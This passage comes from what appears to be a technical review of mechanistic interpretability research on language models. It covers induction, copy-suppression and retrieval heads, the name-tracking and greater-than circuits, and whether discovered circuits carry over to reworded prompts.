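That correlation explains much of the earlier evidence. Ablating the top induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy. But when Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads in place, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters did no more damage than ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

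The result depends on what "in-context learning" means. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Both findings can be right, because long documents repeat names and phrases that a model can copy. In a task like naming capitals, the model can't copy the answer because it isn't in the prompt.

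Yin and Steinhardt refute the claim that the simple mechanism, or a loose version of it in the same heads, accounts for few-shot learning in larger models. They don't show that induction heads stop working as models grow. Some function-vector heads start out as induction heads early in training, which suggests that the simpler mechanism may help them form.

### Copying words as well as tokens

A model may have more than one method even for plain copying. Many words take up several tokens ("waxwing" may split into "w", "ax" and "wing"), and a mechanism that copies one token at a time would have to find its place in the earlier text again at each step. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified a second group of heads that copy whole words, which they call concept induction heads.

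To test for these heads, the researchers built prompts in which a multi-token word was about to recur, copied one head's output from such a prompt into one without the repetition, and measured the probability of the word's second token, the token after next. A head that carries only the next token would raise the probability of the first token but not the second. The heads that raised the second token's probability tend to attend to the end of the earlier word, where models usually store its meaning, while token-level heads attend to the next token to copy.

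The team then gave four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters a list of ten words, followed by a matching list to complete. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not the copying of nonsense. Ablating the token-level heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense but left translation largely intact. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because each group of heads could do it alone. The pattern held in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but the effect of removing token-level heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

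When 32 token-level heads were ablated, the models paraphrased text they were asked to copy. Llama-2-7B kept a sentence's meaning but changed or moved some of its words, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a one-line list comprehension.

Concept heads also seem to carry word meanings independently of language. The researchers copied the outputs of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7B from a prompt translating a Spanish word into Italian to a prompt translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to give the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Copying the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the answer's language but kept its meaning. The two kinds of head overlap, since the top concept head in each Llama model was also its top function-vector head.

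The token-level route can copy any sequence, including nonsense. Translation requires the concept route, which works only on words that are meaningful to the model. The copying task in the Pythia study used real English words in random order, so its circuits could include both routes, although the words were all single tokens.

### Copying a rule from the examples

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found a mechanism with the same two-step structure as an induction head, except that it carries forward a rule instead of a token. Their prompts contain sums that are all off by one, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and then ask for "3+3=". All six models they tested learned to answer 7 and improved with more examples. In the main test, the expected answer never appeared among the examples' answers, so the models couldn't have copied it.

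Ye and colleagues traced the behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 9B with path patching, a form of activation patching that follows an effect along chosen connections. On their account, the early layers prepare the ordinary answer, 2, after "1+1=". When the text then gives 3, previous-token heads record the discrepancy at the position of the 3. At the final "=", a second set of heads, which they call function induction heads, attends back to the answers in the examples, picks up the recorded discrepancy and adds 1 to the new sum. A third set, in the last two layers, seems to combine the results.

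Replacing the outputs of six function induction heads with their outputs on correct sums cut accuracy on an altered addition task from 86% to 0%. The model went back to ordinary addition and got every sum right. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had almost no effect.

No single head adds one, but nine heads together produced a clean increment. When Ye and colleagues added each head's output to a simple prompt, one head promoted the next number, another suppressed the number before, a third favoured all larger digits and a fourth suppressed the original number. This resembles the successor heads' mixture of an exact successor and a bias towards later items, except that here different heads produce the different effects. The researchers did not analyse the heads' OV circuits, so it is unknown whether any of the nine is a successor head. At least some can't be simple successor heads,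 because their effect changed when the examples were off by two or by a negative number.

Ablating the six heads also sharply reduced accuracy on sums that were off by two, on multiple-choice questions where every answer was shifted by one letter, and on a cipher that shifts letters through the alphabet. Some accuracy remained on the questions and the cipher, so other parts of the model must contribute. The researchers found the same three groups of heads in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, though the last group was weaker in Mistral. In Llama-2 7B, the function induction heads do not overlap with the function-vector heads identified in previous work, which are in much earlier layers.

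The evidence for the circuit has some gaps. To save computing power, the researchers searched for it on prompts with four examples, where the model was right only 33% of the time, and then analysed it on prompts with 16 examples. The circuit doesn't fully meet their standards for faithfulness and completeness, and they did not test it on natural text. They claim only one case of function induction, for rules that shift an answer by a fixed amount.

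Addition in base 8 follows a more complicated rule. A model can sometimes get the right answer by adding 2 to the base-10 sum, as with 25 + 16, which is 41 in base 10 and 43 in base 8. It should add 2 only when the last digits add up to 8 or more, and when they add up to 8 or 9, it has to change both digits (13 + 35 is 48 in base 10 and 50 in base 8). Gemma-2 9B made the correct adjustment in only 14% to 16% of the cases that needed one, and it made an unnecessary adjustment in 7% of the cases that didn't. Ablating the six heads removed every adjustment, right or wrong.

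## Copy suppression heads and retrieval heads

Heads that copy from earlier text can copy the wrong word. After "All's fair in love and", a model that relies on copying will put too much probability on "love". In GPT-2 Small, head 10.7 counteracts this by lowering the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) claimed that this is the head's main role across GPT-2's whole training distribution. That is a stronger claim than Gould's team made for L12H0, which had at least two roles.

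### A head that seemed to give wrong answers

Researchers first noticed head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small on a name-tracking task, where it made the model worse. The model reads a sentence about John and Mary in which Mary gives something away, and it should predict "John" as the recipient. Three heads are mainly responsible for copying "John" to the output, and head 10.7 lowers the probability of "John". Researchers called it a negative head. The label fit this task because the copied name is always the right answer, so suppressing it can only hurt performance. But in ordinary text the copied token is often wrong, and the head reduces the model's loss overall.

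McDougall and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers raise the logit of a token that already appears in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends from the current position back to that token.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the token's logit.

Head 10.7 searches the context for the token the model is about to predict, so its behavior depends on the layers before it. An induction head instead searches for an earlier copy of the token the model has just read.

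To see whether this happens outside the name task, the researchers ran the model on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that head 10.7 affected most, which account for half of its benefit to the model. They counted a case as copy suppression if a token from the text was among the model's top ten predictions just before the head, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. 80% of the sample met these criteria. In one example, the head suppressed a repeat of "Adobe" in a sentence about Adobe users and their easy-to-guess passwords.

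### The whole vocabulary

The weight analysis resembles the one for successor heads, but it covers every token in GPT-2's vocabulary instead of a few hundred list items. The first table is again the product W_U × W_OV × MLP0(W_E). If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, attending to a token should lower that token's logit more than almost any other. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten most suppressed. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78% of cases.

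The second table covers where the head looks:

W_U × W_QK × MLP0(W_E)

Each row represents a token the model is predicting, and each column represents a token that might appear earlier in the text. Each entry is the attention score the head would give that pair. In 95.7% of rows, the highest score is in the column for the predicted token itself.

That second result might instead come from the head attending to tokens that resemble the current one, because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. The researchers tested this by replacing the vector for the predicted token with MLP0's output for the same token, which is what a plain matching head would read. Tokens then matched themselves much less reliably, so the head seems to respond to predictions.

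These tables test generality across items about as thoroughly as possible. But they use an idealised input, where the current position contains only one prediction and the earlier position only one token. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the QK table does not fully reflect how the head works on real text.

### Deleting everything except the explanation

Instead of ablating the whole head, McDougall's team removed everything it does *except* copy suppression, and measured how much of its effect survived. They restricted the head in two ways:

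- **What it writes.** Each attended token could only push the output against its own direction in the unembedding matrix. After attending to "love", the head could lower "love" (and, to a lesser degree, tokens with similar vectors), but it could not promote "war" or anything else directly.
- **What it reads.** They kept the head's output only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at the current position, and replaced the rest with averages.

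They then compared the model's output probabilities with those of the intact model, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression left) / (divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

If, for example, removing the head shifts the output by 0.10 on this measure and keeping only its copy suppression shifts it by 0.02, then copy suppression explains 80% of the head's effect. Averaged over OpenWebText, the measured figure was 76.9%. Restricting only the head's writing preserved 81.1% of the effect, and restricting only its reading preserved 95.2%, so most of the unexplained effect comes from what the head writes. On the 1% of predictions that the head affects most, copy suppression explains 88.1% of the effect.

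This test is much harder than measuring faithfulness on a prompt set, because the researchers did not choose the texts. It is also more demanding than the sorting rules Gould's team used for L12H0, because it checks the head's output.

The 76.9% figure does not account for how strongly the head attends, because the ablation leaves the head's real attention weights in place on the tokens it keeps. The researchers say they cannot predict precisely when copy suppression will switch on, or by how much. The ablation keeps 5% of the earlier tokens, which is a generous allowance in a long text. A stricter version, which let the head read only the directions for tokens the model was predicting, recovered less of the effect. The figure also covers only what head 10.7 writes directly to the output. Most of the head's benefit comes by that route, but some goes through later components such as head 11.10,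 another negative head.

### Why ablations can mislead

Copy suppression makes other heads look less important than they are. If a researcher ablates a head that copies "John", the model no longer predicts "John" as strongly, so head 10.7 has less to suppress and the answer partly recovers. This recovery is called self-repair. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main copying heads in the name task, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Backup heads, which start copying when the main heads are ablated, accounted for some of the rest.

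An ablation that does little damage is poor evidence that a head was unimportant, at least when a suppressor sits in a later layer. Methods that search only for components that help with a task can leave suppressors out of the circuit.

### Other tasks and other models

On factual questions about countries, the same two GPT-2 heads again look like negative heads. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that they mainly make the model less likely to output the country named in the prompt, as copy suppression predicts. When the researchers removed the country's identity from the heads' outputs, the probability of the correct answer rose only slightly, so something else in the last layer suppresses the correct answer.

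Copy suppression can look like a preference for the truth. When a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, a head that suppresses copied tokens makes the model more likely to output the learned fact. The reproducibility study *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* attributes the behaviour of heads that favour factual answers to this general suppression, not to selective suppression of false statements.

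There is less evidence from other models. Anthropic lists copy suppression among the mechanisms often found in a few heads across many models, but gives no figures. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found a head that lowers the model's prediction of the repeated name in each of three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and traced its development through training. Suppression develops later than copying, which makes sense if its main use is to correct copying. But the researchers chose each head by its effect on the name task, where suppression helps because the repeated name is the wrong answer. Finding out whether any of these heads suppresses copying throughout ordinary text would require the full test.

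In the very small model studied in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), a copy-suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head, so it cannot read that head's output and correct its mistakes. Ablating the copy-suppressing head left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss slightly, which suggests that it mostly fine-tunes the model's confidence.

### Finding a sentence in a long document

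Retrieval heads copy from far back in a long text. Wu, Wang and colleagues identified them in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2025) with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a researcher inserts an unrelated sentence (the needle) into a long document (the haystack) and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. In their example, the needle is a sentence that recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park as San Francisco's top activity.

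As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the single position it attends to most is inside the needle and holds the token the model is producing. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens it gets credit for. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, covering three sets of needles and documents, 20 document lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten needle positions.

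"Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality" calls any head with an average retrieval score above 0.1 a retrieval head. Between 3% and 6% of heads qualify, while 45% to 73% score exactly zero. Fewer than 1% score above 0.5. The threshold is low, so many of these heads copy only a small part of a typical needle.

Wu and colleagues then masked the heads, which removes them from the computation. In a version of Llama-2-7B extended to read 80,000 tokens, masking the top 20 retrieval heads cut the needle score to 63.6, while masking 20 random heads left it at 94.7. When weaker heads were still active, the model often gave only part of the needle, such as mentioning the park but not the sandwich. When they masked more heads, it made up fluent answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

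They also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on questions about recent news articles, on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and on MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects). The table gives accuracy in percent, except for the news questions, where it gives an F1 score, which measures how closely the words of the model's answer match the correct answer.

| Test | No masking | 50 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 retrieval heads | 100 random heads |
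|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions (F1) | 55.7 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 32.3 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, reasoning written out | 45.1 | 22.1 | 34.4 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| MMLU, reasoning written out | 43.6 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 54.2 |

The news questions give the clearest result, because masking random heads has no effect on the score. Wu and colleagues also conclude that written-out reasoning depends on retrieval heads and that answering from memory doesn't. MMLU supports both claims, but GSM8K supports only the first, since a model that gets 2.5% right without writing out its reasoning has almost no room to do worse. Masking random heads also halves the GSM8K score when the model reasons in writing, so part of the drop comes from removing a hundred heads of any kind.

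### Which models have them

Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads in all eleven models they scored, from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families. The models range from 6 to 34 billion parameters and include a mixture-of-experts model. In an appendix, masking retrieval heads also hurt the performance of Jamba, which combines attention with a different kind of sequence processing.

Retrieval heads form early and persist through later training. Retrieval scores in a base model correlate with those in models derived from it at 0.84 after training on longer texts, 0.87 after chat training and 0.91 after conversion to a mixture of experts. Between model families the correlation is about zero, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different pretraining. However, this comparison shows very little, because head numbers don't correspond across separately trained models.

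The proportion of heads that are retrieval heads varies more than the first results suggested. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) compared models of the same size with different head widths. Models with wider heads had a higher proportion of retrieval heads and did better on long-context retrieval, although their pretraining loss was similar. The figure of about 5% may therefore partly reflect design choices shared by the models Wu studied.

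### The same heads every time?

Wu and colleagues found that retrieval heads differ in how often they activate. Twelve heads in the extended Llama-2-7B and 36 in Yi-6B-200K were active on at least one token in every test. Weaker heads responded only to certain phrases.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, examined this token by token in five models, using random strings as needles so that no model could already know the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads met the copying condition at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met it at least once. The heads active at each step overlapped only partly with the 20 that scored highest on average. Heads in both sets made up 35% of the heads that were in at least one.

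Almost all the active heads seem to come from the top tenth of the model's heads, which looks a lot like a fixed pool. Lin and colleagues conclude that the active heads are not merely rotating within a somewhat larger fixed pool, citing the fall in overlap to 0.12 when they compare the active heads with the top 100. But 13 heads can fill only 13% of a list of 100, so the average overlap would be 0.13 even if every active head were always on the list. The reported 0.1236 is about 95% of that maximum.

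Their masking experiment has a similar problem. At each step they ran the model, noted which heads attended to the token the model was about to produce, masked those heads and ran the step again. Retrieval collapsed, while masking the same number of heads from the fixed list did much less damage. But some heads on a fixed list will be inactive at any given step, so masking them has no effect. The experiment does show that the model can't fully replace the active heads immediately, even though some heads from the fixed list take over when others are masked.

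The difference was modest in a practical test. Lin and colleagues used the attention of five heads to choose which passages the model could see while answering HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. Choosing the five heads again at each step raised F1 by 5 points over a fixed five in Llama-3.1-8B and by less than 2 points in three other models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed five scored 4 points higher.

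Changing the task affects which heads are selected more than changing the token does. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) selects heads by how much they attend to relevant passages in realistic questions. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selects them for ranking documents by relevance. The table compares each group with the heads that score highest on the needle test. The last column gives the overlap expected between two random selections from a model's 1,024 heads.

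| Heads compared with the needle-test heads | Model | Heads in common | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-focused, top 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 1 |
| Query-focused, top 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4 |
| Document-ranking, top 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.06 |
| Document-ranking, top 8 | Mistral 7B | 2 | 0.06 |

Masking the top 32 query-focused heads made Llama-3.1-8B fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the top 32 heads by Wu's score did far less damage. So Wu's score doesn't pick out the heads that matter most for the needle test, even though it is based on that test. One likely reason is that the score counts only attention to the exact token the model is producing. A head that locates the right passage while other heads copy the words would score zero.

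Changing the language has a smaller effect. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) looked for retrieval heads in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans. Of all the heads it found, 57.6% served all five languages in Qwen2.5-7B, 45.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and 41.5% in Phi-3.5-3B. In the Phi model, another 20.3% served only English.

### Two kinds of evidence for generality

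Nearly all the evidence for copy suppression comes from one head in one small model. It includes an analysis of the head's weights across the whole vocabulary and a test on ordinary text. The evidence for retrieval heads comes from many models, each tested on hundreds of constructed documents, and from experiments that masked the heads.

The difference comes partly from the mechanisms themselves. Copy suppression heads attend to the token the model is about to predict. This is a relation between two tokens, so a researcher can write it as a table and check every entry. Retrieval heads attend to the words that answer the question, which depend on the whole text, so a table of token pairs can't express the rule. It would be easy to check whether retrieval heads copy those words, though. If they do, their OV tables should have their highest values on the diagonal, as an induction head's do.

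The needle test also doesn't show what these heads do in ordinary text, where nobody has planted a sentence and asked about it. A version of McDougall's ablation could test this by restricting each retrieval head to raising the logits of the tokens it attends to, then measuring how much of its effect on ordinary documents remains. Until someone runs it, the evidence supports the claim that models which read long texts have a small group of heads for finding and copying information, but not that copying is the main function of any one head.

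## Name-tracking and greater-than circuits on changed prompts

Researchers first noticed head 10.7 on the name-tracking task, in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is formally called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. An induction head needs only one other head to work, but this circuit is a long chain, so a change in wording could break it in more places.

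### Seven groups of heads

GPT-2 Small is good at the task. Over 100,000 prompts it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference between the two names was 3.56. Wang's team proposed that it follows three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

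They found the heads with path patching, working backwards from the output. They first looked for the heads that directly affect the answer, then for the heads that influence those, and so on.

| Group (number of heads) | Where they act | What they attend to | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token (2) | Word after the first "John" | First "John" | Mark that word as coming after "John" |
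| Induction (4) | Second "John" | Word after the first "John" | Signal that "John" is a repeat and where it first appeared |
| Duplicate-token (3) | Second "John" | First "John" | Send the same signal by a shorter route |
| S-inhibition (4) | Last word | Second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers (3) | Last word | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers (2) | Last word | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
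| Backup name movers (8) | Last word | Varies | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. These heads pass on two signals, the name to avoid and the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the signals with prompts in which one of them pointed to the wrong name, and the position signal had the larger effect. So the induction heads in this circuit do something unusual, supplying a pointer to where "John" was instead of promoting the word that followed it.

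To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. It did worse on completeness, which requires that removing the same heads affect the circuit and the full model similarly. A search for heads that would most violate this found a gap of 3.09, also 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

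### When both names repeat

If the three steps are right, the model should have no name left to output when both names appear twice, because step 2 removes both. Wang and colleagues tested prompts with an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from under 1%. When the extra sentence mentioned John again instead, the model was wrong only 0.4% of the time, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

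The procedure explains why the model gets worse, but not why it still answers correctly about three-quarters of the time. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the original circuit on similar prompts, including some that mention Mary three times. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

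| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness | Faithfulness with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.79 |

The circuit did better than the full model on prompts that the circuit's algorithm can't solve. Nainani's team traced this to the ablation. On the original prompts, "John" is the only repeated name, so the circuit's connections from the input to the duplicate-token heads start at the second "John". The changed prompts also repeat "Mary", but ablating everything outside the circuit cuts the connections from the second "Mary". The heads then detect only one repeated name, which is always the wrong answer, and the circuit avoids it.

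Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts. The same heads mattered most, and the circuits needed no new ones. Adding 10 connections from the second "Mary" brought the circuit's score down close to the model's, and a third "Mary" required 10 more. They conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well.

The heads carry over to the changed prompts, but the three-step procedure does not. With the added connections, the circuit detects both repeated names and must choose between them, and the procedure has no step for that. The choice seems to depend partly on word order, since the model does better when Mary's name comes first. Head 2.2, a previous-token head, attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the researchers propose it as one place where the choice happens.

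A much simpler rule, "avoid the name mentioned last", would give the right answer on all these prompts, because John is always the last person mentioned. That rule can't fully explain the behaviour either, because a second "Mary" wouldn't hurt a model that relied only on it. The behaviour looks like a mixture of cues that usually give the same answer.

### Which years come later

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien gave GPT-2 Small prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. They measured the total probability of the valid years minus the total probability of the invalid years, and the model scored 81.7%.

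Seven attention heads, including head 9.1, GPT-2 Small's successor head, attend to the "32" and bring it to the end of the prompt. The heads shown in the paper mostly promote the start year itself, and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 turn that into a preference for later years. The MLPs of layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of all later years, while the layer 11 MLP favours roughly the next 50. The ten most important neurons in layer 10 together perform a rough version of the comparison, though no single neuron does it.

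To test the circuit, the researchers gave the rest of the model a start year ending in "01", and the model kept 89.5% of its score. When they instead gave the "01" year only to the circuit, the score fell to −36.6%, so the model mostly predicted impossible years.

They then tried other prompts.

| Prompt (YY is a two-digit number) | What the model did | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Predicted later years | Kept 98.8% of performance |
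| "The price of that watch ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | Predicted larger numbers | Kept 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Predicted larger numbers | Kept 67.8%, or 90.3% with one more MLP and two more heads |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | Repeated YY | Model used other heads and MLPs |
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Predicted later years, wrongly | Same circuit |
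| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Predicted larger numbers, wrongly | Same circuit |

The last two rows are the best evidence that one mechanism serves many prompts, because we wouldn't particularly expect a model with separate rules for each kind of sentence to make the same mistake on both. The circuit seems to respond to a number followed by the start of another number in a sentence about a range, whichever way the range runs.

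The fourth row shows a case where the model didn't use the circuit, even though the circuit could have answered the prompt. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. The MLPs could still be looking up a memorised set of later years for each start year, in which case the circuit would apply a narrow table in many contexts. The researchers describe these tests as mainly qualitative, and they ran them only on GPT-2 Small.

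### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

Rai and colleagues wanted to show that one faithful circuit can combine separate mechanisms, so they mixed tasks that a model clearly solves in different ways. In one experiment, half the prompts were sums such as "10 + 50 =" and half tested entity binding, or keeping track of which thing goes with which. For example, a prompt puts a medicine in box D and a rose in box C and ends with "Box D contains the", so the answer is "medicine".

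They ran the search in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured faithfulness on new prompts from each task.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit's edges show that the model does not have one mechanism for both tasks, though the last row alone could easily suggest that it does. Of those edges, 28% also appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the circuit for sums, 55% only in the circuit for entity binding, and 2% in neither.

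The result was the same in GPT-2 Small when the researchers mixed name-tracking prompts with repeated sequences of names. The mixed circuit matched a dedicated name-tracking circuit once name-tracking prompts made up 40% of the set. A cruder search method reproduced the effect in seven of nine task pairs. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on sums but only 0.08 on entity binding.

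### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

The larger experiment tested whether a model can also use several mechanisms for a single task. Rai's team wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the complexity, the wording or the subject matter but keeping the same kind of answer. The seven versions of name tracking included passive sentences, three people instead of two, letters instead of names ("Person X and Person Y"), and an extra sentence repeating the recipient's name, as in Wang's and Nainani's tests. In the fourth task, sequence completion, the prompt repeats a list of names several times and the model has to continue the last repetition, as an induction head would, so the task doesn't involve counting.

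For each version, the researchers found a circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They then ran transfer tests between versions that differed in only one respect. For a circuit from version i on the prompts of version j, they calculated

shortfall = faithfulness of j's own circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

A transfer failed if the shortfall was larger than the chance variation between random samples of the test prompts, typically about 6 points on a scale where 100 means a perfect match. The researchers tested GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each only on tasks it could do reasonably well.

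| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name tracking | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer both ways, but the total is weak evidence about circuits in general because 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding. Sequence completion transfers best, which fits the evidence that induction heads handle almost any token. It was also the easiest test, because its three versions differ only in how many earlier names the model must match to find its place.

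The largest drops came from changing which item the question is about. The prompts listed the same eight objects in eight boxes and differed only in which box the last sentence mentioned. The table shows part of the result for Qwen.

| Circuit found on questions about | Tested on first object | Fourth | Seventh | Eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First object | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Fourth object | 1.35 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
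| Eighth object | 1.22 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

On questions about the eighth object, the first-object circuit scores 0.27 and the eighth-object circuit scores 0.93. (For the first-object circuit on first-object questions, the paper reports 0.93 in its text but 0.80 in its full table.) Qwen correctly answers at least 96% of the questions about the first, fourth and seventh objects, so it can do the task throughout the list.

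According to Rai's team, a one-way transfer may mean either that one mechanism includes the other or that the two are distinct and partly overlap. They treat only the seven pairs that fail to transfer in either direction as strong evidence of different mechanisms. Four of these pairs are in name tracking, and three of those four are the change from names to letters, once in each model. The other three pairs are in entity binding, and all involve the eighth object.

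As a remedy, the researchers propose grouping prompts before searching for circuits. They calculate how much each edge matters on each prompt and cluster prompts with similar patterns. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, the clusters largely separated the two versions. The circuits found on the clusters showed a clear split in four of the seven pairs, compared with two when the prompts were grouped at random. For the other pairs, clustering was no more informative than random grouping.

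### A circuit for each template

Finding a different circuit for each kind of prompt may also mean that the search is unreliable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) tried to separate the two causes by distinguishing resampling variance, where new prompts from the same template give a different circuit, from rephrasing variance, where rewording the prompts does.

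They traced part of the resampling variance to EAP-IG, the search method that Rai's team used for its main results. EAP-IG moves gradually from the corrupted input to the clean one, and scores a component by multiplying its total change by the answer's average sensitivity to it. Suppose a component doesn't change in the first half of the path, when the answer's sensitivity to it is 3, and rises by 2 in the second half, when the sensitivity is 0. EAP-IG scores it 2 × 1.5 = 3, although its change never affected the answer. Their own method, CEAP, multiplies change by sensitivity within each step, then adds the results, and gets 0 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 0. Across repeated samples from one template, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

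The effect of wording remained with the steadier method. The researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. The tasks were name tracking, the year task and subject-verb agreement. Prompts from different templates used different circuits in every case. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups.

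Wu's team also tested models that other researchers had trained with most of their weights set to zero, which makes circuits smaller. These models still used different circuits for different templates. The circuits overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The increased overlap therefore doesn't show that the models' methods for different templates had merged.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because a task can appear in endlessly many templates. But if the templates fall into a few groups, as they did for subject-verb agreement, one circuit per group would be enough. Wu and colleagues report that Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), who used a different search method, also found that circuits depend on the template and proposed studying templates instead of tasks.

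Nearly all of this evidence concerns which edges the circuits contain. Bayat Makou's team found copying circuits that had different edges but did the same computation, so low overlap doesn't show that the computation changed. Wu's team reports an intervention, which is a better test, but only for a single case. When they took a circuit that promotes plural verbs on one sentence and patched it on another, the model favoured singular verbs instead.

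### Which failures show a different computation

Transfer is better evidence than overlap, but Rai's failure criterion accounts only for chance variation in the test prompts. The researchers never reran the search to measure how much a circuit's score varies by chance between searches. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same version have an edge overlap of 0.58. The median overlap is 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way, and 0.45 for pairs that fail both ways. By this measure, one-way pairs are no more different than pairs that transfer both ways, and only the pairs that fail both ways stand out.

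The two one-way results for addition are probably unimportant. In Rai and colleagues' table, every addition circuit scores at least 0.90 on every version tested, and no shortfall exceeds about 3 points. The two results count as failures because the test scores for addition barely vary.

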